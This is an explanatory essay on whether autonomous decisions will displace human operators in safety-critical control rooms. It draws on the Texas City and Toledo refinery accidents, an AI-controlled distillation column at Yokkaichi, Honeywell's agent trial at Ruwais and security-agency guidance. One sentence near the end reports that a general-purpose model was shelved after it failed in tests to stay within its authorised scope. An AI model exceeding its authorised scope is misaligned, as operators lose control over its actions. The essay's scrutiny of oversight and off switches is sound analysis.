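# Are autonomous decisions inevitable in safety-critical control rooms? The arguments for and against continued human intervention

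## Control rooms, the decisions made in them, and what "inevitable" could mean

A control room is a place, on site or remote, from which people monitor and direct a hazardous or vital process. Chemical plants, nuclear reactors, power grids, air traffic services, metro lines, driverless-car fleets and ambulance services all have them. Operators read instruments, answer alarms, talk to colleagues in the field and adjust equipment that may be hundreds of kilometres away. Machines have long done part of this work and now do more of it. In 2025, Pöhler, Flegel, Mentler and Van Laerhoven reviewed the research in *Keeping the human in the loop*, published in the journal *i-com*, and asked whether people will end up with no decisions left to make. They thought this unlikely in the near future and possible after that. How far their reasons hold depends a good deal on which decisions they mean, since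 even a single plant involves many kinds.

### A tower at Texas City

In 2005 the BP refinery in Texas City, Texas, had a distillation tower, the raffinate splitter, that separated a mixture of hydrocarbons into a lighter and a heavier product. A pump sent liquid from the bottom of the tower through a furnace and back into the tower, where the lighter part boiled off and rose. Some of the circulating liquid went through a valve to storage as the heavy product.

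The liquid level in the bottom of the tower had to stay within bounds. A transmitter measured the level and sent the reading to the control room. When the operator set the outlet valve to automatic, a controller compared the reading with a target and opened or closed the valve to hold the level steady. This is closed-loop control, in which a person chooses the target and the controller's output changes the process directly, without anyone entering the valve's position.

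Alarms made up the next layer. One sounded when the transmitter's reading reached 72 per cent, or about 2.3 metres of liquid. A separate hard-wired switch was designed to sound another at about 2.4 metres, whatever the transmitter showed. An alarm changes nothing in the plant, so the board operator, who sits at the control panel, has to work out what has gone wrong and respond.

The last layer acts without the operator. An interlock is a simple, separate device that forces the process into a safe condition when the process passes a fixed limit. A typical one cuts the fuel to a furnace that has become too hot. Relief valves work on the same principle, but mechanically. The splitter had three, which opened when the pressure rose past their setting.

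On 23 March 2005 all these layers came into play during a start-up. The night shift had filled the tower until the level instrument read 100 per cent and had left it in high alarm, according to the timeline in Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion*. The day shift began feeding the tower again at 9:52 a.m., at a rate of 20,000 barrels a day, but opened the valve for the heavy product only at 12:41 p.m. By then liquid had submerged the transmitter, and its reading no longer showed the true level. *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, a March 2025 digest from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes the outcome. The relief valves opened, which protected the tower from high pressure but discharged flammable liquid into a drum with a stack open to the air. The drum overfilled, liquid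 shot out of the stack, and the explosions and fires that followed killed 15 people and injured 180.

An autonomous decision is an action that a machine selects and carries out without a person approving it first. By that definition, the level controller made autonomous decisions whenever it was in automatic, and the spring-operated relief valves made one on 23 March. For a spring, a controller or a neural network, the practical question is whether something happens in the plant before anyone has agreed to it, even if some people would call the spring's action a reflex. Refineries had controllers of this sort, worked by compressed air, before they had computers. Autonomous decisions therefore came to control rooms decades ago, and the dispute now is over how many more will follow and of what kind.

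Operators mostly handle what the controllers cannot. The CSB calls this an abnormal situation, meaning a disturbance that the basic control system cannot cope with. Such situations tend to set off many alarms. Before a fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in September 2022, the board operators received more than 3,700 alarms in twelve hours and as many as 281 in one ten-minute period, according to a summary of the official report by AIHA (2024), an American association of occupational hygienists. A person can respond to about ten in that time. According to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*, neither the relief valves nor the safety instrumented systems, which are interlocks built from sensors, logic and valves, kept liquid from overflowing into the fuel gas system. Safety+Health's *Fatal chemical release prompts safety board’s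 call for ‘preventive safeguards’* reports that two workers then opened a pressurised vessel to drain it, perhaps believing that it held a mixture of amine and water, and released naphtha. Those who want people out of the control room can point to the overloaded operators, while their opponents can answer that the automatic systems produced the overload and then failed to contain the result.

### In, on and out of the loop

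Engineers usually describe a person's part in a decision as in, on or out of the loop. A person in the loop must approve each action, a person on the loop watches and can override, and a person out of the loop has no part in the action while it happens. At the splitter, an operator who moved the outlet valve by hand was in the loop, one who watched the controller move it was on the loop, and everyone was out of the loop when the relief valves opened.

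When a distracted or unsure operator does nothing, the action is delayed if the operator is in the loop but goes ahead if the operator is on the loop.

One control room can use all of these arrangements at once. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) match them to tasks in critical infrastructure. They would leave people out of the loop for balancing loads on a power grid within milliseconds, where nobody could act fast enough, provided that the design assures safety. They put people on the loop for steady operation and predictive maintenance, and in the loop for restoring service after a failure, since a wrong step there could do great harm. They reserve a fourth arrangement, human in command, for crises. In it, people set the goals, safety limits and escalation rules, and the machine works within them. The scheme is sensible, but they argue for it from the literature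 and do not test whether a person on the loop can take back control in time.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) complains about roughly that gap. It argues that the phrase "human in the loop" now serves mainly to reassure, and its title likens this use to greenwashing. Part of its argument is that the loop in early work by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and others was a real circuit in a remotely operated machine. Sensors sent signals to a controller, the controller sent commands to motors, and a person could join the circuit. In everyday speech, though, keeping someone "in the loop" means only keeping them informed. A person can be part of an information loop and have no influence on the control loop, and the phrase hides the difference.

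Wilson and colleagues mainly criticize the phrase "human in the loop" as applied to systems that produce decisions about people, where no signal returns to its source and the loop is only a figure of speech. They accept that the loop exists in the control of machines, so the phrase misleads least in control rooms. Their distinction is still useful there. At Texas City, the board operator had full control of the outlet valve all morning, but the level transmitter was under liquid, so he lacked the information he needed to use that control. Asking whether a human is in the loop is less useful than asking for the details Wilson and colleagues want from anyone who claims human oversight: who is involved, where that person sits, what the person can see, when the person can step in, and whether stepping in has any effect.

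### Four stages of a decision

Another problem with loop language is that it treats a decision as a single unit. Sheridan and Verplank's older scale did the same. It ran in ten steps from fully manual to fully automatic, which implied that every gain in automation takes away an equal amount of human control. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. They meant the model to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, and they stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

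The layers of the splitter look quite different under this model:

| Layer | Gathers information | Analyses it | Chooses the action | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level control in automatic | Transmitter | Controller | Controller | Outlet valve |
| High-level alarm | Transmitter | Alarm system, then operator | Operator | Operator, by moving a valve |
| Relief valve | Valve | Valve | Valve | Valve |

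An AI system that ranks alarms by importance belongs in the first two columns. It takes no autonomous decision, because an operator still chooses what to do. But an operator with 281 alarms in ten minutes will see little beyond the top of the list, so whoever designed the ranking has already made much of the choice. Two hazards arise here. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, and deskilling is the loss of manual and diagnostic skill through lack of use. Experimental results on both complicate any simple plan to keep a person in charge.

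The four stages are useful for describing how work is divided between people and machines, but they are a poor guide to how well the people will do their part. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of people and automation in complex process control, report that models of this type were of little use in predicting operator performance.

### Whether the process can stop

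How much depends on that person varies with how quickly the process can reach a safe state, meaning a condition such as shutdown in which it can remain without doing harm. Some processes can reach one in seconds, while others have none they can reach quickly.

John McDermid, an engineer who directed a programme on the assurance of autonomous systems, argues in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) that people can override a machine only if they have the time to understand what it is about to do, the knowledge to judge it and the skill to do something else. He adds that the knowledge should come from a source other than the machine, because an operator who knows only what the system displays can do little except click "OK". Where time, knowledge or skill is missing, people exercise control earlier, when they decide whether to let the system run at all.

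The safe state determines what they have to establish at that earlier point. If stopping is harmless, an automatic off switch is enough. McDermid gives the example of stock exchanges whose computers suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. The people who approve such a system need to know that the switch detects trouble reliably and acts fast enough. If stopping could cause harm, the machine has to keep working until it reaches what he calls a minimum risk state. A car may need a few tens of seconds to pull over, while a ship may need several days to reach port, or may hold its position and wait for a rescue crew. McDermid considers this case the hardest to assure because the designers have to show that the system stays safe while parts of it, possibly including the AI, have failed.

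A process that can simply stop needs a person less than one that must keep running, because a simple device can stop it and people can then take hours to decide what to do next. When a process must keep running, good decisions are needed under bad conditions, when instruments are most likely to be misleading. A capable person would be most valuable then, although it is not guaranteed that a person would make good decisions.

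Shutdown is also not always as harmless as it looks, because the plant must eventually start up again, and the splitter exploded during a start-up.

### The review's two cases

Pöhler and colleagues searched Google Scholar for peer-reviewed work in English, published from 2000 to October 2024, on automation in safety-critical settings. The search returned more than 1,200 items, and they also followed the reference lists of well-known papers. They read 120 items in full, kept 85, and grouped the findings by theme. This method suits a survey of opinion in a field, but it is weaker as a test of who is right, because they do not rate the quality of the studies or report how many support each finding. Their rules excluded blogs and white papers, yet their 113 references include a YouTube video and a white paper from the chipmaker NXP.

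The paper's case for autonomy starts with the load on operators, who face thousands of alerts and make more mistakes under pressure. Machines react in milliseconds, while human vision needs about 200 milliseconds. Machines also follow the same protocol every time and save money. In the paper's reading, operators are fairly willing to hand over routine tasks as long as they keep the consequential ones.

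Pöhler and colleagues also revise the Fitts list. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, working on air traffic control, listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. People were better at detecting faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, exercising judgement and reasoning from particulars, among other things. Pöhler and colleagues give examples of machines doing nearly everything in the human column. Laser and hyperspectral sensors detect things the human eye cannot. A 2015 neural network misclassified 4.5 per cent of images in a standard test, against about 5 per cent for expert humans. AlphaZero mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. A mammography model beat a standard risk calculator at predicting breast cancer within five years. GPT-4 scored among the top tenth of candidates in a simulated bar exam, although the paper they cite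 for this, by Martínez, disputes that ranking.

None of these results comes from a control room. A photograph in a test set has a correct label and a game of Go has fixed rules, whereas an operator may face a tower whose instrument gives a wrong reading. Newer AI systems would provide more impressive examples but would not close this gap. The revised list does show that nobody can justify keeping people in control rooms by claiming that humans are generally better at perception or reasoning, so the justification has to concern particular tasks in particular plants.

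The claim that lower costs and reduced liability will speed adoption has even less support. The authors cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which dealt with human performance, not costs. They cite the same work for the claim that more automation means better results. The meta-analysis did find this for automation that works properly, but it also found that the more automated a system was, the worse people performed after it failed. The authors' argument for autonomy leaves out that second finding. They also count operators' growing dependence on reliable machines as a point in favour of autonomy, even though they call it automation bias, which they treat as a danger elsewhere in the review.

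The authors base their case for human intervention on liability, moral judgement and novelty. Courts and regulators mostly hold operators or their employers to account, so the authors think the chain of responsibility from machine to human must stay intact. They want to avoid what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where no person can fairly be blamed for harm because a machine made the decision. They also argue that people should never fully delegate choices that involve values, such as who gets scarce help in an emergency, and that unforeseen events require flexibility that machines lack.

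These points deserve better support than the paper gives them. It cites the NXP white paper for one statement that machines cannot reason morally. The point about flexibility contradicts the paper's own revision of the Fitts list, which used AlphaZero as proof that machines had made great progress in flexibility. Both statements could be true if "flexibility" meant one thing in a board game and another in a failing plant, but the paper does not draw that distinction.

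Pöhler and colleagues also use Texas City as an example of over-dependence on automation, made worse by systems that failed to warn the operators. There is some support for the failure to warn. EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* quotes a BP spokesman as saying that the company's investigators assumed in their interim report that the tower's redundant alarms had not worked. There is much less evidence of over-dependence. The tower was already in high alarm before the day shift began. BP's own *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* found that staff had omitted steps of the start-up procedure and that the board operator overfilled and overheated the tower without understanding what would follow. The CSB noted that some employees in key roles had worked twelve-hour shifts for up to 39 days in a row, and that spending decisions had weakened operator training and the staffing of the control board.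 Its announcement, *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, which followed interviews with 370 witnesses, blames deficiencies throughout the company. One of the two works that Pöhler and colleagues cite here dates from 2005, before the CSB had finished its investigation. An interlock that cut off the feed at a high level might well have prevented the explosion, which would make Texas City a better argument for adding an autonomous decision than against it.

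Pöhler and colleagues favour a hybrid in which routine work is automated and people can intervene when the stakes are high. In the body of the review they write that operators will "always" be the final backstop, but in the conclusion they ask whether the human share will shrink until machines control everything, and answer "Maybe." They add that in some cases only the lack of a legal framework seems to prevent this.

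### Four claims in one word

"Inevitable" can refer to at least four different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. For example, if people remain in the control room because the law requires it, they will stay until the law changes, but that does not show that machines cannot do the work or that people make it safer.

People who call autonomous decisions inevitable may mean that autonomy is technically possible, with a machine able to make decisions to the required standard in both normal and abnormal conditions. Trials during normal operation support this claim only for normal conditions. Much also depends on the operating limits, the bounds within which an automatic system may act. A controller with narrow limits can be fully autonomous within them but no help outside them, and operators then have to take over the process when it is in its worst condition.

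Autonomy is economically compelled if owners who keep people in a decision will lose out to competitors who do not. Figures on cost, output and staffing would help test this claim, but owners also cut staff without automating their work. At Texas City, BP's savings had affected the staffing of the control board, though no machine had taken over the board operator's work.

The claim that autonomy is safer requires a fair comparison between the machine as installed, with its submerged transmitter, and operators as they actually work, some of them on their thirty-ninth consecutive day. Serious accidents are rare, so a short clean record proves little. The comparison must also include the machine with a person supervising it, an arrangement that does not automatically combine the strengths of both. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and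 AI together did worse, overall, than the better of the two alone.

Finally, autonomy is legally permitted when no statute, licence or regulator requires a person to be involved. The rules vary by country and industry, and legislatures can change them. A law may also require a person to be involved without ensuring that they have the time or information to do anything useful.

Pöhler and colleagues treat these claims as one when they call more autonomous decision-making "a natural and necessary evolution", citing its efficiency, its control of risk and the new supervisory role it gives people. A decision can pass to a machine because the machine is capable, cheap and lawful, even if it is not safer.

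## Chemical plants: a distillation column controlled by AI and a trial of an autonomous control room

At Texas City, the operators lost control of the liquid level in a distillation tower. At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, an AI system has held the level in another such tower since 2022, while the people in the control room mostly watch. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, which was the synthetic-rubber business of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, supplied the AI. At Ruwais in Abu Dhabi, its American competitor Honeywell used an AI agent to deal with abnormal situations, which is a harder part of the operators' work. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. The companies behind the Ruwais project have published much less about how it went.

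### Two valves that operators set by hand

The Yokkaichi column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. Waste heat supplies part of the heat and steam supplies the rest. The operators wanted to use as much waste heat as possible while keeping the liquid level steady and the product pure, but these aims conflicted. A sudden rainstorm or snowfall could also cool the column and upset the balance between them.

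Most of the plant needed no such attention. Like other chemical plants, it has a distributed control system (DCS), a network of controllers that read the instruments and move the valves. The usual type of controller, called PID, adjusts a valve according to how far the reading is from its target, how long it has been off and how fast it is changing. A plant may also have advanced process control (APC), which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and adjusts the PID controllers' targets accordingly. According to Yokogawa's announcement of the first test (2022), PID works poorly when there are several disturbances at once, and APC works poorly when there is rapid vaporisation or a large change in the composition of the material.

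Plant staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* said they had tried and failed to automate the column's two key valves with the DCS and with APC. Operators therefore moved the valves themselves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article that Yokogawa sponsored.

Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, explained the choice of column at a Yokogawa conference. The team kept PID and APC wherever they worked and looked for a task that still needed frequent manual action and had a clear aim, useful data and a real effect on quality and energy use. The choice was sensible, but it limits what the result can show about other work in the plant, because the problem was narrow and well measured. Operators had been making a new decision four times an hour,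 so people would usually have some time to notice a poor setting.

### How the controller learned

Yokogawa's system uses reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which sequence of actions brings the greatest total reward. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures using Knowledge, Dynamic Simulation* (2019) defines it similarly and notes that it had already been used to tune PID controllers. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) recommends it for processes too complex or random for traditional methods to control well.

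The reward is a number calculated by a function that engineers define. For a column like this one, it might rise with the use of waste heat and fall when the level strays or the product becomes less pure. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, whose group developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, calls the design of this reward function the key to reinforcement learning. People therefore still make an important decision, but months in advance. If the function gives too much weight to saving steam, the program will learn to save steam in ways that make something else worse, such as the product's purity.

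A good controller also has to look beyond the immediate reward, because a valve setting that saves steam now may cause trouble in an hour. The standard way to express this is the Bellman equation:

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ · E[max Q(x′, b)]

Here x is the present state of the column and a is an action, such as a pair of valve settings. Q is the total reward expected from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. The immediate reward is r, and x′ is the next state. The last term is the expected value, E, of the best action b in that state, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

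In an invented example, γ is 0.9. Opening the waste-heat valve wide earns a reward of 5 now but leaves the column in an unsteady state, from which the best possible total is 20. The value of this action is 5 + 0.9 × 20, or 23. A smaller movement earns only 3 now but leads to a steadier state, from which the best possible total is 30. Its value is 3 + 0.9 × 30, or 30, so the program should choose the smaller movement.

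Nobody knows the true values for a real column, so the program must estimate them over many rounds of practice, and every estimate contains errors. If it rebuilt its strategy around the latest estimate each time, one bad round could leave it with a poor strategy. *Dynamic Policy Programming* (2010) proposed reducing this risk by changing the strategy in increments, so that it retains the results of earlier rounds. The quality of the final strategy then depends on the average error over all the rounds, and errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. However, a simulator that misrepresents the plant could produce errors that always point the same way, which would not cancel out.

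Yokogawa and the Nara institute built on this method in 2018 and called the result Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, or FKDPP. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) explain in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* that a chemical process has so many units that ordinary reinforcement learning needs vast numbers of samples and a prohibitive amount of computing. With ten possible settings for each valve, two valves have 100 combinations and ten valves have ten billion. The factorial method in FKDPP breaks the choice into smaller parts so that the program need not consider every combination. The kernel method estimates the value of an unfamiliar state from similar states already sampled.

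FKDPP is therefore very different from a chatbot. It takes measurements as input and outputs valve settings. It does not take instructions in language, so it cannot misread them.

### From the simulator to the valves

Trial and error on a live column would be dangerous, so FKDPP learned on a simulator that the team built from the Yokkaichi column's design information and operating data. Yokogawa had already tried FKDPP on a training rig with three linked water tanks in 2019 and on a simulation of an entire plant in 2020.

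Engineers then ran the model against past data to see whether its control was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. They also ran it on live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. When the engineers could not explain the model's behaviour or see a clear saving in energy, they sent it back for more training.

For the next six months the AI proposed settings, and operators decided whether to accept them and typed the accepted values into the DCS themselves. With operators in the loop, human oversight was unusually good because they had the knowledge, skill and time to disagree. They had adjusted these valves for years, could watch the effect of each setting on the column, and at the old pace had about a quarter of an hour between decisions.

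The companies connected the AI to the valves in closed-loop control only after that. Fixed rules limited the settings it could apply. The plant's existing alarms and interlocks remained active, and the companies had planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned. Operators had moved from in the loop to on the loop, and could switch the AI off at any time and return to ordinary DCS operation.

One of the plant staff said that during the first 35 days he received several calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. It was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of, and it could work both valves together, which he said a person could not do. The run continued and the product stayed within specification, so leaving the AI on turned out to be right.

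The calls still weaken the case for counting the off switch as a safeguard. The operators could stop the AI, but some of them evidently did not feel free to do so without asking. They also could not easily tell an unusual but sound movement from a faulty one, because the system's advantage was that it did things they would not have done. While an operator is on the phone, the AI keeps control of the valves. A written rule that anyone may stop the system at once, without having to justify it afterwards, would have been easy to add.

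### The results at Yokkaichi

The first closed-loop run lasted from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Control Global reports that during those 840 hours no operator took over manually and the column made no product outside its specification. Yokogawa made a slightly weaker claim in 2022, that the test needed only monitoring and "basically" no human intervention.

ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023, after nearly a year of further operation. According to Yokogawa (2023), it had kept the level stable while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C over the seasons, and cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40 per cent compared with manual control. By 2026 the AI had been in routine use for more than four years, and Sakura said the model had caused no problems in that time. Plant staff say it keeps the level within 5 per cent of the target, and they hope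 to reduce that to about 2 per cent.

All these figures come from the companies, one of which sells the system. The Japanese government subsidised the first test through an industrial safety programme. The Yokogawa manager who proposed the test had served with his counterpart at the plant on a committee that drafted official guidelines for judging the reliability of AI in plant safety. Both knew the subject well, but neither was an independent examiner. FKDPP also won a 2025 award from the trade magazine Chemical Processing. According to the magazine's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes*, experienced engineers judged the entries on their significance, novelty and breadth of use, which is different from auditing the steam measurements.

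According to a footnote to the 2023 announcement, the 40 per cent saving is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may not be all the steam that the column consumed. If maintaining the level took a quarter of the total, for example, the saving would be 10 per cent of the total. Yokogawa does not give the quantities. The saving may still be large, and a controller that adjusts two valves together, at any hour, plausibly wastes less heat than a busy person who returns to them every 15 minutes.

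Yokogawa's accounts are slightly inconsistent about how well the model coped with changes to the plant. In 2023 the company said the model was robust because the same version could stay in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. It later wrote that a new, more stable version began work in April 2022, after such a shutdown. Both could be true if there was a second shutdown or if the new version was only a light revision. The inconsistency matters because a model that still works after equipment changes needs much less checking by people than one that engineers must retrain each time.

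Even a perfect record of this length is only modest evidence of safety. If failures requiring a manual takeover occurred at random, once every 12 days on average, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of a 35-day run without one. By the same arithmetic, four years without a failure would be consistent with an average of one about every 16 months. That is a very good record for a controller, but fatal accidents must be far rarer, and four years on one column cannot show that they are.

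The results are fairly good evidence that, for this one task in continuous operation on a column with conventional protection, a machine can take the decisions that experienced people used to take, and that an owner can find the arrangement worth keeping for years. In the interview, the plant staff put the reliability of the current model at 100 per cent. They also pointed out that they could simply stop it and go back to the DCS, which probably explains some of their confidence.

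### An agent for abnormal situations at Ruwais

Borouge makes plastics at a complex in Ruwais that it expects to become the world's largest petrochemical site. *Honeywell and Borouge Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Petrochemical Operations in UAE* (June 2025) announced that the two companies would test agentic AI alongside other machine learning. Their stated aim was the industry's first AI-driven control room for full-scale, real-time operation.

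At Yokkaichi the AI took over a repetitive adjustment during normal running, and people still dealt with whatever went wrong. At Ruwais the AI was supposed to handle those problems itself, which is a central part of an operator's job. If a machine can do that reliably, one of the best arguments for keeping people in the control room becomes much weaker.

The trials took place in 2025 in a live production environment. The fullest description of what happened is one sentence in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, by Ford (2026) of Honeywell: an AI agent "autonomously identified and corrected abnormal situations with minimal operator oversight". Ford adds that the agent operated in a closed loop, so its corrections took effect without an operator entering them. He does not list the situations it corrected or the equipment it could adjust, and he gives no count of successes and failures.

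"Minimal operator oversight" could mean that an operator watched the agent closely and seldom needed to step in, which would be evidence that the agent did well. It could also mean that operators paid the agent little attention, which would show only that the managers were willing to take the risk. Borouge and Honeywell could settle this by publishing how many people were watching, how often they overrode the agent and whether they were right to. Ford argues that plants need explicit rules for what an AI may recommend, what it may carry out and when people take precedence, but he does not set out the rules that applied at Ruwais.

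Borouge announced the results of its trial in January 2026. According to the company's statement, carried in Zawya's *Borouge advances industry-first AI autonomous operations at ruwais facility*, the results "indicate the potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20 per cent, cut downtime by 20 per cent and lower operating costs by up to 15 per cent. These figures are projections, and Borouge does not report that the plant achieved any of them during the trial. The company also claims that the technology improves safety, but gives no figure. The 575 million dollars of value mentioned in the statement was the 2025 target for Borouge's whole programme of AI and digital projects, which included more than 200 projects in 2024.

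In June Honeywell (2026) presented Experion Cognition, the product that came out of the work, and planned to put it on sale in the third quarter of the year. The head of its process automation business said that the product "brings autonomous control rooms into production". According to the same announcement, the Ruwais work is a proof of concept, and Borouge is continuing to demonstrate the potential of autonomous operation and to assess whether it can extend the technology to other facilities. Presumably, then, Borouge does not yet have a finished autonomous control room.

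One figure in the June announcement does appear to be a measurement. Honeywell wrote that in several pilots the platform made predictions an average of five to ten minutes before alarm incidents. NCN Magazine's *Honeywell Unveils Commercial Launch of AI-Powered Control Room Assistant Following Successful Pilot* gives the same figure for Experion Operations Assistant, an advisory tool that Honeywell tested with partners including Chevron and TotalEnergies. The tool, now a feature of Experion Cognition, uses language models to warn operators of developing problems, and the operators decide what to do. The figure therefore indicates how early the software can warn people, but not how well an agent acts on its own.

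| Claim | Origin | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 840 hours without manual takeover | Yokkaichi column, January–February 2022 | Measured by the companies |
| 40 per cent less steam | Yokkaichi column, about a year of operation | Measured by the companies, against the steam formerly used to hold the level |
| Warnings 5–10 minutes before alarm incidents | Pilots of Honeywell's advisory tool | Measured by Honeywell, as an average |
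| Up to 20 per cent more efficiency, 20 per cent less downtime, up to 15 per cent lower operating costs | Ruwais trial | "Potential" |

Five or ten minutes' warning would help an operator who can use the time, but how much it helps depends on the number of false warnings, which Honeywell does not report. The board operators at Toledo were already overloaded, and more messages would not have helped them unless nearly all the messages were right.

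Predictions also become harder to check once an agent acts on them. When an advisory tool predicts an alarm and nobody intervenes, the alarm either occurs or doesn't. But if an agent has already moved a valve and no alarm follows, it may have prevented a disturbance, or there may have been none to prevent. A count of situations "corrected" can't distinguish these cases, so Honeywell would need to have the agent predict without acting some of the time, or compare similar units with and without it.

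Honeywell has been more cautious with buildings, where less can go wrong. In October 2026 it launched Forge Cognition, a related product for running them, after testing it at the headquarters of the chipmaker Nvidia. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* that the chief technology officer expects humans to run it for now.

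### The shortage of experienced operators

Besides energy and cost, both sets of companies give the same reason for going further, which is that experienced operators are retiring and plants struggle to replace them. Masataka Masutani, who was in charge of production technology at the Yokkaichi plant's owner, said in 2022 that the workforce was ageing and that there were too few people to take over. Honeywell claims that Experion Cognition helps less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's, and that each operator can take on a wider range of responsibilities.

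This is a serious argument, because the realistic alternative to an AI controller may be an inexperienced operator, or an exhausted one like some of those at Texas City. Making a small correction every 15 minutes, day and night, is also a poor use of a skilled person. Yokogawa reports that automating this work reduced both workload and mental stress at Yokkaichi.

But the companies give no figures for vacancies or for how long it takes to train a replacement, so it is hard to say how far the shortage forces plants to adopt AI. A plant short of operators can also pay them more, train them on simulators or improve its conventional automation. If the shortage is real, it supports the claim that owners are under economic pressure to adopt autonomy, but it is not evidence that AI is safer than a well-staffed control room.

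The argument also implies that the off switch will become a weaker safeguard each year, even if the equipment doesn't change. When operators at Yokkaichi stop the AI, someone has to set the two valves by hand. Everyone on the team in 2022 had recently done this, but fewer people will have that experience as veterans retire and newcomers learn the job with the AI running. Skill loss of this kind is a well-studied problem with automation. One member of the plant staff thought people could also gain new know-how by watching the AI's unexpected valve movements. That may be true, but watching the AI work well doesn't give them practice at taking over when it works badly.

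Giving each operator more to supervise creates a similar difficulty. One operator can supervise three units instead of one as long as they do not all need attention together, but a power failure or a storm can upset all three at once. An owner who has used the AI to reduce staffing will then have fewer people available when the AI is most likely to be outside the conditions it learned from.

### What the security agencies advise

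In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology is the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. BP was among the companies that contributed to the advice, which is voluntary, unlike the EU's AI Act.

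The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own, and that language models can produce plausible but false statements. An operator who receives an invented reading or explanation may then confidently do the wrong thing.

The agencies do not object in general to machines making safety decisions. They list safety instrumented systems, which shut down equipment without human approval, among the older forms of automation. An engineer can read the logic of such a system, test it and know what it will do at the limit. Nobody can do this to the same standard with a language model. The agencies call it an open question whether the tools researchers are developing to explain AI decisions will ever be adequate for industrial control.

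They advise owners to limit the use of AI that controls equipment directly without a human in the loop, warning that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also want owners to try established methods first, test in simulation before going live, and set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people. Staff should keep their manual skills and learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or what they see and hear themselves.

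The Yokkaichi project meets most of this advice, although it began five years earlier. The team used AI only where conventional control had failed, trained it in a simulator and kept the old system as a fallback. FKDPP is not a language model, and it does not decide when to trip the column. It does control the valves without a person approving each movement, a practice the agencies would like owners to limit. ENEOS Materials limited it to two valves within fixed bounds, and allowed it only after six months with operators in the loop. After that, approval of every setting would seem to add little except practice for the operators.

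The Ruwais trial is harder to classify because Honeywell's announcements do not make clear whether the agent that acted on the plant relied on a language model. The agencies observe that plants typically use language models in their business systems, well away from the equipment, and other kinds of machine learning nearer to it. Honeywell has put language models into a control-room tool, where they advise people. If the agent at Ruwais also relied on one, the question is whether correcting an abnormal situation counts as a safety decision.

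Honeywell could argue that the agencies' advice does not apply to its agent, which is only a better controller: it acts early, while the process is still within its limits, and separate safety systems stand ready if it fails. But Honeywell also markets the agent as a way to increase safety by stopping abnormal situations before they develop. If a plant comes to rely on it for that purpose, and perhaps employs fewer operators as a result, the agent's decisions affect safety even though the safety systems are separate, and the agencies' advice should apply.

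The concern about scope extends beyond industrial products. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shelved its general-purpose model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

### How far interlocks answer the worry

"The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said of the Yokkaichi column, and this is the strongest reply to fears about AI controlling a chemical plant. An interlock responds to a high liquid level in the same way whether the cause is a stuck valve, a tired operator or an AI that learned the wrong response in a simulator. The owner therefore has to show that something else will catch the AI's dangerous mistakes in time, since nobody could prove that it will never make one.

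The quality of the AI matters even with good interlocks. Suppose that faults in the controller push a column to its safe limit once a year, and that the interlock fails one time in a hundred when the plant needs it. An uncontrolled event should then occur about once in a hundred years. With the same interlock and a worse controller that reaches the limit ten times a year, it should occur about once in ten years. A controller that saves energy by running closer to the limits could reduce the safety margin without anyone having decided to reduce it.

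The calculation also depends on the two layers failing independently. The submerged transmitter at Texas City would have given an AI the same misleading reading it gave the operator, and an interlock wired to it would not have helped. The protection layer needs its own sensor, logic and means of stopping the flow. In the example above, if one faulty transmitter could both mislead the controller and disable the interlock, the uncontrolled event could happen as often as that transmitter fails.

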